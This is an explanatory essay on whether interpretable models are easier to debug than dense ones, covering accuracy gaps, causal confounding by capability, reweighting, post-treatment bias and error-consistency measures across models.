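# Capability gaps when transparent and dense models are compared on debugging

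## Transparent and dense models, and the accuracy gap between them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, into an output, such as the name of a bird or the next word. It does this by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers. Most of those numbers are weights, which determine how strongly one internal unit affects another. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right more often. The finished network may work very well, but people can understand little by looking at its weights, and when it goes wrong its makers often cannot tell why.

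Much interpretability research analyses an ordinary network after training, while other researchers build the network so that people can read it from the start. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two approaches by where the readable parts sit. If interpretability is built in, those parts lie on the path of the computation, so changing them changes the output. A transparent model is built this way, with its architecture or training constrained so that people can read its internal parts. A dense model, which many papers call a black box, is an ordinary network trained without such a constraint. Nearly all its weights are nonzero, and people analyse it only after training.

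One hope for transparent models is that people will find and fix their faults more easily. Testing this means comparing a transparent model with a dense one, but the transparent model also tends to perform worse at its task.

### One dense model and three transparent ones

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, is an example of a dense model. Its last layer receives 2,048 numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the photograph. For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the network picks the class with the highest total. To find out why it answered "quill", a person would have to read 2,048 coefficients for that class alone, and the features they multiply are often hard to describe in words. The earlier layers are even harder to interpret, because a single weight in a dense network can take part in many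 separate computations and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from this difficulty.

The lightest remedy is a sparse readable output layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the backbone, the large part of a network that turns an input into features, exactly as it was. They refitted only the last layer, adding to its training objective a penalty on the coefficients β:

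λ [ (1 − α) · ½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ ]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets how it is split between the squares of the coefficients and their absolute values. The absolute-value part drives most coefficients to exactly zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate layer. The features left for the class "quill" included one that responds to feather-like texture and one that responds to the glass bottle in the background. A person can read that list, but the backbone that computes the features is as opaque as before.

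A concept bottleneck model predicts through concepts that people have named in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a short list of concept values and f makes the final prediction from that list alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the prediction is a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value, and the model then recalculates the grade. For bird photographs, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the prediction is one of 200 species.

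The accuracy figures below depend on how f and g are trained. In a sequential bottleneck, g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's outputs. In a joint bottleneck, both learn together, and training minimises the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts (this λ is unrelated to the one above). A small λ lets the model predict concepts less accurately in order to predict labels more accurately. A later variant, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which can hold more information.

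Weight-sparse networks apply the constraint to every weight matrix. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. The remaining mechanisms can be small enough to draw. For example, when a Python string opens with a single or double quotation mark, the model has to close it with the same kind. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first unit's output to find the opening quote and copies the quote's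 type to the end of the string. The whole mechanism uses 12 units and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Accuracy, loss, bugs and edits

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples (those not used in training) that a model gets right. Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a model that assigns probabilities to possible answers, loss is usually −log p averaged over examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If two models both pick the right answer, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, they have the same accuracy, but their losses are 0.11 and 0.51. Studies of language models mostly report loss, and studies of image classifiers mostly report accuracy.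 Either can measure capability, which is how well a model does its task. The capability gap is the difference in capability between a transparent and a dense model.

A bug is a systematic cause of wrong outputs, so one misnamed bird does not count. Debugging means finding, explaining and correcting such a fault. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, planted a bug by pasting land birds onto forest backgrounds and water birds onto lakes and oceans, then training a ResNet-50 to tell the two groups apart. The network learned to rely on the background, and recognised water birds 96% of the time on water but 67% of the time on land. Ghosh and colleagues extracted readable rules from the network, saw "forest" in the rule behind a misclassified water bird, and retrained the network with extra layers that remove background information.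 Accuracy on water birds was then about 90% on either background.

Editing is one way to correct a model's mistakes. *SALVE* (2025) describes it as changing a model's behaviour without full retraining, usually through targeted updates. An edit might remove one coefficient or alter one weight. The radiologist's correction of a bone spur is more limited, since it fixes the prediction for one patient and leaves the model unchanged.

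Reading a model can also reveal a bug that nobody planted. Gao and colleagues traced how a weight-sparse transformer computes how deeply a Python list is nested, and found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text grows, so they correctly predicted that the model would get the depth wrong on long lists. The bug was easier to see in this transparent model, but long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

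### How large the gap is

Ghosh and colleagues also published a table a few years ago that clearly shows the accuracy gap. They were proposing a rival method, so the concept models in the table are baselines, and they ran each one over five random seeds.

| Task | Backbone | Black box | Concept embedding model | Sequential concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
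| Birds, 200 species | Vision transformer | 0.92 | not tested | 0.86 |
| Animals (AwA2) | ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Animals (AwA2) | Vision transformer | 0.99 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Fluid around the lung, chest x-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The x-ray row gives AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; the other rows give accuracy. With a ResNet-101 backbone, the sequential bottleneck trails by 23 points on birds and by one point on the animal photographs. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the animal dataset's rich concept labels.

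The gap is just as uneven in newer work. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.919 for a black box on the birds and between 0.64 and 0.76 for existing concept models, while on the more varied aPY dataset the best concept models match the black box. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared a concept bottleneck with an ordinary linear layer on the same ResNet-50 features, using 100 ImageNet classes. The linear layer reached 91.3% and the bottleneck 82.3%. Training the bottleneck to imitate the linear layer raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the bottleneck stayed much further behind, at 33.6% against 47.3%.

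The other transparent designs also lose performance, by differing amounts. Wong and colleagues' sparse output layer scored under two points lower than the dense layer on ImageNet, 72.2% against 74.0%, but beat it at spotting insults in online comments. Part of the ImageNet drop came from their choice to use the sparsest layer whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the best. For weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues found that zeroing more weights in a model of fixed total size made the mechanisms easier to read but worsened the loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both counts, but they describe its use of training compute as extremely inefficient.

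A concept model can score highly even when its concepts contribute little to its predictions. Tapli and colleagues showed this for a popular recent design in which both g and f are linear. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so the named concepts drop out of the calculation. Such models still scored above 85% on the 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law. On the bird benchmark, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers only on the attribute labels that human annotators had given each photograph. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while a joint concept bottleneck scored 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%. Much of the extra accuracy came from cues elsewhere in the image that leak into the concept scores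 or bypass them. The annotations are noisy, with one paid annotator per photograph, so 37.5% is not an upper limit. Even so, a model that named birds only by their listed attributes might trail the black box by much more than the table suggests.

### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Rudin objects to comparisons that put unequal effort into the two kinds of model, such as one between CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, and a deep network from 2018. She also objects to comparing models only on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them improved accuracy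 by much more.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once one counts the whole process of turning data into knowledge. They concede that accuracy almost always trades off with sparsity, particularly in very small models. For image networks they go further and say that many designs gain interpretability without losing accuracy, citing the concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues among them. That example only partly supports the claim. On knee x-rays, the bottlenecks matched or slightly beat the standard network, but on birds the standard network got 17.5% wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the sequential one 24.3%.

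The same numbers support her point about effort, though. The sequential bottleneck trailed by about 7 points in 2020 and by 23 in the 2023 table, on the same bird dataset but with different backbones and training recipes. Tapli and colleagues held the ResNet-50 features fixed and cut the shortfall from nearly 6 points to about 1 by changing only the outside model that supplied the concept scores. With the strongest backbone they tried, it fell below half a point. A good part of any published gap may therefore come from how the particular model was built rather than from transparency itself.

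Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the trade-off between accuracy and transparency should vanish for some problems. When outcomes are noisy, such as who will fall ill or which cable will fail, no model predicts them well, and many different models are about equally accurate. If the set of such models is large, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones, some of the models will be simple. Recent results on tabular data mostly fit this explanation. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a model that adds up readable curves for single columns and pairs of columns, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 datasets. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides modest contrary evidence, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for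 a readable additive model.

Rudin acknowledges a limit to her argument. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so the label carries no noise and there may be no large set of equally good models to choose from. She grants that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language, the kinds of data used with the concept bottlenecks, sparse output layers and weight-sparse transformers in the debugging literature. An accuracy gap is common on such data but not inevitable, and its size has to be measured for each pair of models.

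The accuracy gap makes it hard to show that transparency helps with debugging. In the first row of the table above, the black box misidentifies about 120 of 1,000 bird photographs and the sequential bottleneck about 350. If two groups each spent an hour debugging one of these models, the group with the bottleneck would have nearly three times as many failures to examine and far more room to improve accuracy. If that group reported more bugs and larger improvements, we couldn't tell whether it did better because its members could read the model or because the model was weaker.

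## How an accuracy gap distorts a debugging comparison: a causal analysis

A transparent architecture can change how many bugs people find along two paths. One runs through readability. The other runs through capability, since a less capable model has different bugs, which may be easier or harder to find whether or not anyone looks inside. With arrows for causes:

architecture → readability → debugging success

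architecture → capability → number and kind of bugs → debugging success

An experiment that gives one group of analysts a transparent model and another group a dense one measures both paths together.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Capability is a mediator between architecture and debugging success when the architecture itself produces the gap, as when Gao and colleagues zeroed more of the weights in a network of fixed size and its loss got worse. But the gap may also arise because researchers used more compute on the dense model, tuned it for longer or gave it better data. This unequal effort is a confounder, because it differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to transparency and affects debugging success through capability. Researchers can remove this confounder by giving both models the same resources, but that does not remove the part of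 the gap that the architecture itself causes.

Whether an accuracy gap is an effect of the architecture or an artefact of the comparison can depend on what counts as equal treatment. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) agrees with Rudin that interpretable models can generally match the accuracy of opaque ones, but adds that setting them up takes extra specialist work. Suppose two teams get a month each, and the team with the transparent model runs out of time. The resulting gap is an effect of the architecture for anyone who has only a month, but may be an artefact of the short budget for anyone who has a year.

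### The total effect and the direct effect

Someone choosing a model to deploy and maintain wants to know the total effect of the architecture, which includes every consequence of the choice. Measuring this effect doesn't require matching the models on capability, because the lower accuracy is part of what the buyer gets. The outcome has to be one the buyer cares about, such as accuracy after debugging or the cost of a year's mistakes, rather than the number of bugs found.

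A researcher who asks whether readability itself helps wants the direct effect, which excludes any effect that passes through capability. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference between direct and total effects with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A doctor needs the total effect to learn how much the drug helps given patients' current habits, but needs the drug's effect at a given dose of aspirin to decide whether patients should take aspirin during the treatment. In a debugging comparison, the architecture corresponds to the drug and capability to the aspirin.

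There are two ways to hold the aspirin still. The controlled direct effect gives everyone the same dose z:

E(Y with drug, aspirin set to z) − E(Y without drug, aspirin set to z)

The natural direct effect leaves each patient at the dose they would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland defined it in 1992 as the pure direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), and Pearl later renamed it. In debugging, the controlled direct effect compares a transparent and a dense model after setting both to the same capability and bugs. The natural direct effect compares the dense model with a transparent model that has somehow kept the dense model's bugs.

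Pearl points out that an ordinary two-group experiment cannot measure the natural direct effect, because nobody can tell how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without treatment. Researchers comparing models can see both sets of bugs, because they can train both architectures on the same data. But training alone doesn't produce a transparent model with the dense model's bugs, so they must either build one or estimate how well analysts would have done with it.

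Even the direct effect of architecture may include more than the benefit of reading a model's internals, because people often find a bug just by trying inputs and looking at the answers. *Pando* (2026) examines this problem in models with a planted decision rule. Some of the models learn to give a true rationale for their answers, some a rationale that describes an irrelevant rule, and some none. If questioning the model yields a good enough description of the rule, an analyst without access to the internals can do as well as one with any method for inspecting them. The benefit of readability is therefore only the improvement it brings over such questioning.

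### A worked example

Suppose analysts debug a dense model with 20 bugs and a transparent model with 40. In both models, they find half of the easy bugs and a tenth of the hard ones, so readability doesn't help them find bugs.

| | Dense model | Transparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 4 | 24 |
| Hard bugs | 16 | 16 |
| Easy bugs found (50%) | 2 | 12 |
| Hard bugs found (10%) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
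| Share of all bugs found | 18% | 34% |

The transparent model appears almost twice as debuggable. The overall rate is a weighted average,

R = Σₖ wₖ dₖ

where wₖ is the share of the model's bugs that belong to type k and dₖ is the share of those bugs that analysts find. For the dense model this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and for the transparent model 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The detection rates d are identical, and the whole difference comes from the weights w. If we give both models an equal mix of easy and hard bugs, each scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

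A common way of scoring explanations doesn't account for the mix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines debugging utility as the probability that people fix an error when they have an explanation, minus the probability when they have none. The mix cancels if both probabilities come from the same model and the same errors, but not if the first comes from a transparent model and the second from a dense one. In the example above, a useless explanation would then score 16 points, assuming that analysts fix every bug they find.

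The reweighting step dates back to 1844, when the actuary Neison objected to a comparison of the average age at death in different English districts because the districts had different age distributions. He proposed applying each district's death rates to the age distribution of London. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method, now called direct standardisation, to his paper. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, connect it to mediation. Their standardised direct effect changes the cause while drawing the mediator from the same fixed distribution for both groups, just as the calculation above used one mix of bugs for both models. If that distribution is the untreated group's own, the result is the natural direct effect.

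The distortion can also favour the dense model. Suppose the dense model has 10 easy and 10 hard bugs, while the transparent one has 10 easy and 30 hard. The extra hard bugs might arise because the transparent model's list of concepts lacks several that it needs, and the resulting errors have no single visible cause. Suppose also that readability helps, and analysts find 60% of easy bugs and 15% of hard ones in the transparent model, against 50% and 10% in the dense one. They find 6 of the dense model's 20 bugs, or 30%, and 10.5 of the transparent model's 40, or about 26%. The transparent model has the lower overall rate even though analysts find a larger share of both its easy and its hard bugs.

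If both models are given the dense model's mix of bugs, the rates are 30% and 37.5%, so the natural direct effect is 7.5 points. With the transparent model's mix, the rates are 20% and 26.25%, a difference of 6.25 points. The transparent model is ahead either way, but no single figure for its advantage is correct when readability helps more with some bugs than with others. Researchers have to choose the mix that suits their purpose and report it. The example shows only what follows if weaker models make more of the easy mistakes, and whether they do has to be tested.

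Reweighting works only if the bug types are fine enough. Keiding and Clayton retell a case from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who asked in 1882 whether medicine was an unhealthy profession. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors in his data died. He would have expected 301 deaths at the national rates for men of their ages, which makes the doctors look unhealthy, but 392 at the rates for the places where they lived, many of them in Copenhagen, which makes them look healthy. "Easy" may be as crude a category as age alone. If the transparent model's easy bugs are the most obvious of the easy ones, analysts will find more of them, and the reweighted rates will still be biased in its favor.

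The calculation also requires a full count of each model's bugs, including those that nobody found. Researchers have that count for bugs they planted, but rarely for bugs that arise on their own.

### Headroom

Comparisons of correction have a similar problem. Suppose a fix removes 20% of a model's errors. A model with 85% accuracy gets 15% of its answers wrong, so the fix raises its accuracy by 3 points. A model with 95% accuracy gets 5% wrong, so the same fix raises its accuracy by only 1 point. The whole difference comes from headroom, the amount of error left to correct. If a study reported gains in percentage points, the weaker model would appear three times as correctable.

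Comparing gains in percentage points can even reverse the ranking. If the 85% model gained 2 points and the 95% model gained 1, the weaker model would look twice as responsive, although its fix removed 13% of its errors and the stronger model's removed 20%. Someone deciding which model to deploy would look at final accuracy instead, and 87% is still well below 96%.

Dividing each model's gain by its error rate before debugging is a sensible but imperfect correction, because some errors can't be fixed, for instance where the test label is wrong. Suppose such errors make up 2 points of each model's error rate, so that 13 of the weaker model's 15 points are fixable and 3 of the stronger model's 5. A method that removes a fifth of the fixable errors gains 2.6 points in the weaker model and 0.6 in the stronger one, or 17% and 12% of their total errors. The weaker model therefore also has the larger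 relative error reduction, although the method worked equally well on both.

### Why equal accuracy does not settle the matter

Comparing only models with equal accuracy may help if the gap comes from unequal resources. If the architecture caused the gap, however, this selects models by a consequence of the architecture, which is the thing under study. Statisticians call the resulting error post-treatment bias.

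*Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes two ways that conditioning on a consequence of the treatment can distort an estimate. First, it blocks the part of the effect that runs through that consequence. This invalidates an estimate of the total effect but is what researchers estimating the direct effect want. Second, it can create an association between the treatment and a hidden factor that influences both the consequence and the outcome. This biases estimates of the direct effect too, even when researchers assign the treatment at random.

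Matching models on accuracy could make transparent models look easier to debug even when architecture makes no difference. Suppose that, for each architecture, half the training runs use carefully labelled photographs and half use carelessly labelled ones. Dense models reach 95% accuracy with careful labels and 85% with careless ones, while transparent models reach 85% and 75%. With either architecture, analysts find 40% of the bugs in a model trained on careful labels and 20% in one trained on careless labels, so both architectures average 30% over all the runs. But if we compare only the models with 85% accuracy, the transparent ones all had careful labels and the dense ones all had careless labels. Analysts find 40% of the bugs in those transparent models and 20% in those dense models, and the difference comes entirely from the labels.

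Randomised experiments on people can go wrong in the same way. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, imagine a trial of whether a civics class raises voter turnout, in which the analyst controls for students' interest in politics after the class. Students who remain uninterested despite the class are poorer, on average, than students who are uninterested without having taken it. They may vote less for that reason, which would make the class appear to lower turnout. Montgomery and colleagues show that, in the linear case, part of the bias equals the hidden factor's effect on the outcome multiplied by the imbalance in that factor between the groups. In the photograph example, the labels' effect is 20 points and the imbalance is complete, so the bias is 20 points. If careless labels had made bugs easier to find, the same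 matching would have favoured the dense models. The bias can have any size and either sign. Of the 75 experimental studies they checked in leading political science journals, 35 had conditioned on a post-treatment variable.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing treated and untreated units at the same value of a later variable has no causal meaning in general, unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. For capability, the two architectures would have to reach the same accuracy on each task without matching, which would make matching unnecessary. Two approaches partly avoid this problem. A researcher who has recorded the labelling quality can compare cases where it is the same. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) also shows that some effects can be recovered without measuring the hidden factors, if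 the treatment acts on the later event through a mechanism independent of the outcome's other causes. That condition would be hard to check for the many things that determine a network's accuracy.

Pearl notes that researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect when they randomise both the treatment and the mediator, which means setting the mediator themselves instead of selecting cases where it already has the right value. This suggests that planting the same bug in two models is a cleaner design than searching for two models with equal scores, because it comes closer to setting the mediator.

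Noise in the scores also makes matching less reliable. On a test of 1,000 photographs, a model that truly gets 85% right will typically score about a point higher or lower by chance. Suppose dense models average 90%, transparent models average 80%, and a researcher selects the models of each kind that scored 85%. On average, the selected dense models were unlucky and the transparent ones lucky. If scores on two such tests correlate at 0.8 within each kind of model, a second test should put the dense models at about 86% and the transparent ones at about 84%. This is regression to the mean, and Shanks (2016) gives the rule in *Regressive research*. When both scores are measured in standard deviations from their own averages, the expected second score is the first multiplied by their correlation.

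Shanks criticised studies of unconscious perception that keep only participants who scored at chance or below on an awareness test. He simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores correlated at 0.28. Those with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 on performance, compared with 101 for everyone, which a researcher could easily mistake for perception without awareness. Many of those participants had scored low on the awareness test by chance. A simple precaution when comparing models is to match them on one test set and check the match on another.

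Instead of matching models, a researcher could keep all of them and control for accuracy in a regression, but noise in the accuracy measurements causes problems there too. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that when analysts control for an imperfectly measured variable, they often attribute its influence to another variable that has no effect of its own. The false-positive rate was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures, and approached 100% in some cases. Collecting more models would therefore make a spurious benefit of transparency look more certain.

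Matching models on accuracy is impossible when their accuracy ranges don't overlap. On the bird photographs in Ghosh and colleagues' table, no concept model was as accurate as either black box. A regression would still produce an estimate by extending the trend among the concept models to accuracies none of them reached. If bugs become much harder to find only above 90% accuracy, the extended line will overestimate how many bugs analysts would find in a concept model at 92%, and the excess will look like an effect of transparency. Reweighting by type of bug has the same limit, since a dense model with no easy bugs provides no detection rate for them. Researchers can create an overlap by shrinking the dense model or stopping its training early, but then they are comparing the transparent model with a dense one that nobody would deploy and that may have bugs the original doesn't.

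### How psychology and neuroimaging dealt with it

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in studies of schizophrenia. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, so researchers looked for specific deficits by finding tasks on which patients did especially badly. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short 1984 memoir, Chapman and Chapman describe how they began to suspect that many such findings, including some of their own, reflected only the general deficit. A generally weaker group falls furthest behind on the tasks that best separate strong performers from weak ones, which tend to be reliable tasks with moderately difficult items. Two tasks can therefore show different gaps even if patients have no particular trouble with either.

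Chapman and Chapman (1973) advised matching the tasks on reliability and on the distribution of item difficulty, using only healthy people to set the standard. Debugging researchers could similarly grade the difficulty of bugs on a third model rather than on either of the two under comparison. Middling difficulty matters here too, because if analysts find nearly all of the bugs, or almost none, the study can't detect a benefit of readability. Baron and Treiman (1980) pointed out in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* that adding a control task doesn't remove the problem, because the control task may separate people less sharply than the task of interest.

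Neuroimaging offers a closer parallel. Researchers look for the brain activity that goes with conscious awareness by comparing trials on which people report seeing a target with trials on which they don't. People are usually also better at identifying the target when they report seeing it, so the difference in activity may reflect performance rather than awareness. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) examines an attempt by Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim to correct for this by keeping only the correct trials and subtracting the estimated contribution of lucky guesses. The subtraction assumes that the brain either processes a target fully or misses it altogether.

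Morales and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials in which the internal signal varied continuously, as decades of work on vision suggest it does. The correction hardly changed the result, leaving much of the activity due to performance. A different correction, which scaled up the weaker signal before subtracting it, removed most of that activity in the simulation. But it required strong assumptions about how brain signals are distributed, and Morales and colleagues concluded that the best method so far was to create conditions in which performance is equal and reported awareness differs. Researchers who use a formula to adjust debugging scores for accuracy have the same problem, because the adjustment depends on a correct model of how accuracy affects bug-finding.

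Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, had already produced such conditions. They flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a shape that masked it, and varied the delay between the two. At delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, people named the shape correctly about equally often but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Brain scans linked reported awareness to activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Lau and Passingham created the equal accuracy by experiment, rather than by selecting cases with equal scores.

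Later work cast doubt on the match. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same result, but argued that people were using different cues at the two delays. At the short delay, target and mask fused into one image, and people could infer the shape from four small triangles left visible in the gaps. At the long delay, they saw the shape. When 22 other participants did a task with a single usable cue, a dot missing from the left or right side of a pattern, equal accuracy came with equal reported awareness. Jannati and Di Lollo acknowledged that their explanation of how the cues had changed people's reports was speculative. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, found a fault in the accuracy score itself, because the effect disappeared in their replication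 once they measured performance with a test free of response bias.

Two models with equal accuracy could still differ in the same way. If a transparent and a dense classifier both identify 85% of birds correctly, one may rely on plumage and the other on the background. An analyst who knows to check backgrounds would quickly find a bug in the second and might find nothing in the first, but would learn very little from this about whether reading the model had helped.

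## Measurements of which inputs weaker and stronger models get wrong

The worked examples above assumed that a weaker model has a different mix of bugs from a stronger one. Researchers can check part of that assumption without analysts by running both models on the same inputs and comparing their errors. A wrong answer is only a symptom of a bug, and two models may misname the same bird for different reasons. Still, people usually start debugging from a model's failures, so they start from different places when two models fail on different inputs. Most of these measurements come from ordinary networks of different sizes, or from networks with some of their weights removed, rather than from transparent models.

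### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two image classifiers each get 90% of photographs right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the photographs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. This high agreement follows from their accuracy alone. If each were 60% accurate, they would agree on only 52%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach:

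c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written as kappa, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated, 1 when the models fail on exactly the same inputs, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts. If the two 90% classifiers agree on 94% of photographs, kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Out of 1,000 photographs, both would get the same 70 wrong, and each would get another 30 wrong alone.

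*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If two models are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's result on some inputs and answers independently on the rest, kappa equals the share of copied results. The classifiers in the example therefore behave as if one copied the other's result on two-thirds of inputs.

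This reading breaks down when accuracies differ, because the weaker model has to fail on some inputs that the stronger one gets right. The first pair in the earlier table of bird classifiers is a black box with 88% accuracy and a sequential concept bottleneck with 65%. They can agree on at most 77% of the photographs, and chance agreement is 61%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.40 even if the bottleneck gets wrong every photograph that the black box gets wrong. Someone who measured 0.35 for this pair and compared it with a scale running up to 1 would badly underestimate how similar their errors were. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models is perfect. Kappa is also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test inputs.

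Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs that both models get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. In the example with 1,000 photographs, it is 70 / 130, or 0.54. The index has no correction for chance, and it overstates the similarity of weak models, whereas raw agreement overstates the similarity of strong ones. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy have an index of 0.05, while two with 40% accuracy have an index of 0.43 because they make so many errors.

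Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks with quite different designs make very similar errors. On 160 line drawings, the highest kappa among the networks they tested was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. On 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, had a kappa of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50. The average kappa between two people was 0.331. A change of architecture therefore need not change the errors much. However, all of these networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and their designs did not restrict which internal features they could use, whereas a concept bottleneck does.

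Accuracy alone doesn't determine which errors a model makes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were as consistent with people in their errors as people are with one another. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model's errors were less consistent with people's.

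### Shared mistakes among language models

If one model calls a sparrow a finch and another calls it a wren, error consistency counts this as agreement, because both are wrong. It also ignores how sure each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both points with a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. They define it for multiple-choice questions. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, add up the products over the options, and average the result over all questions:

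c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

This measure is how often two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives the two options of a question probabilities of 49% and 51%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%, they score 0.50. Error consistency would count them as disagreeing completely, since one is right and the other wrong.

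The expected agreement also changes:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. The last factor is the probability that two unrelated models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. For two models that each have p̄ = 0.6 on ten-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.38, compared with 0.52 for error consistency at 60% accuracy. CAPA then puts the observed and expected agreement into the formula for kappa.

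Goel and colleagues collected 130 language models' answers to two sets of difficult questions and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, to limit the effects of large accuracy gaps and shared ancestry. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The researchers also judged that switching from the transformer architecture to Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

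*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, measuring how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size, but accuracy was still related to agreement after controlling for these factors.

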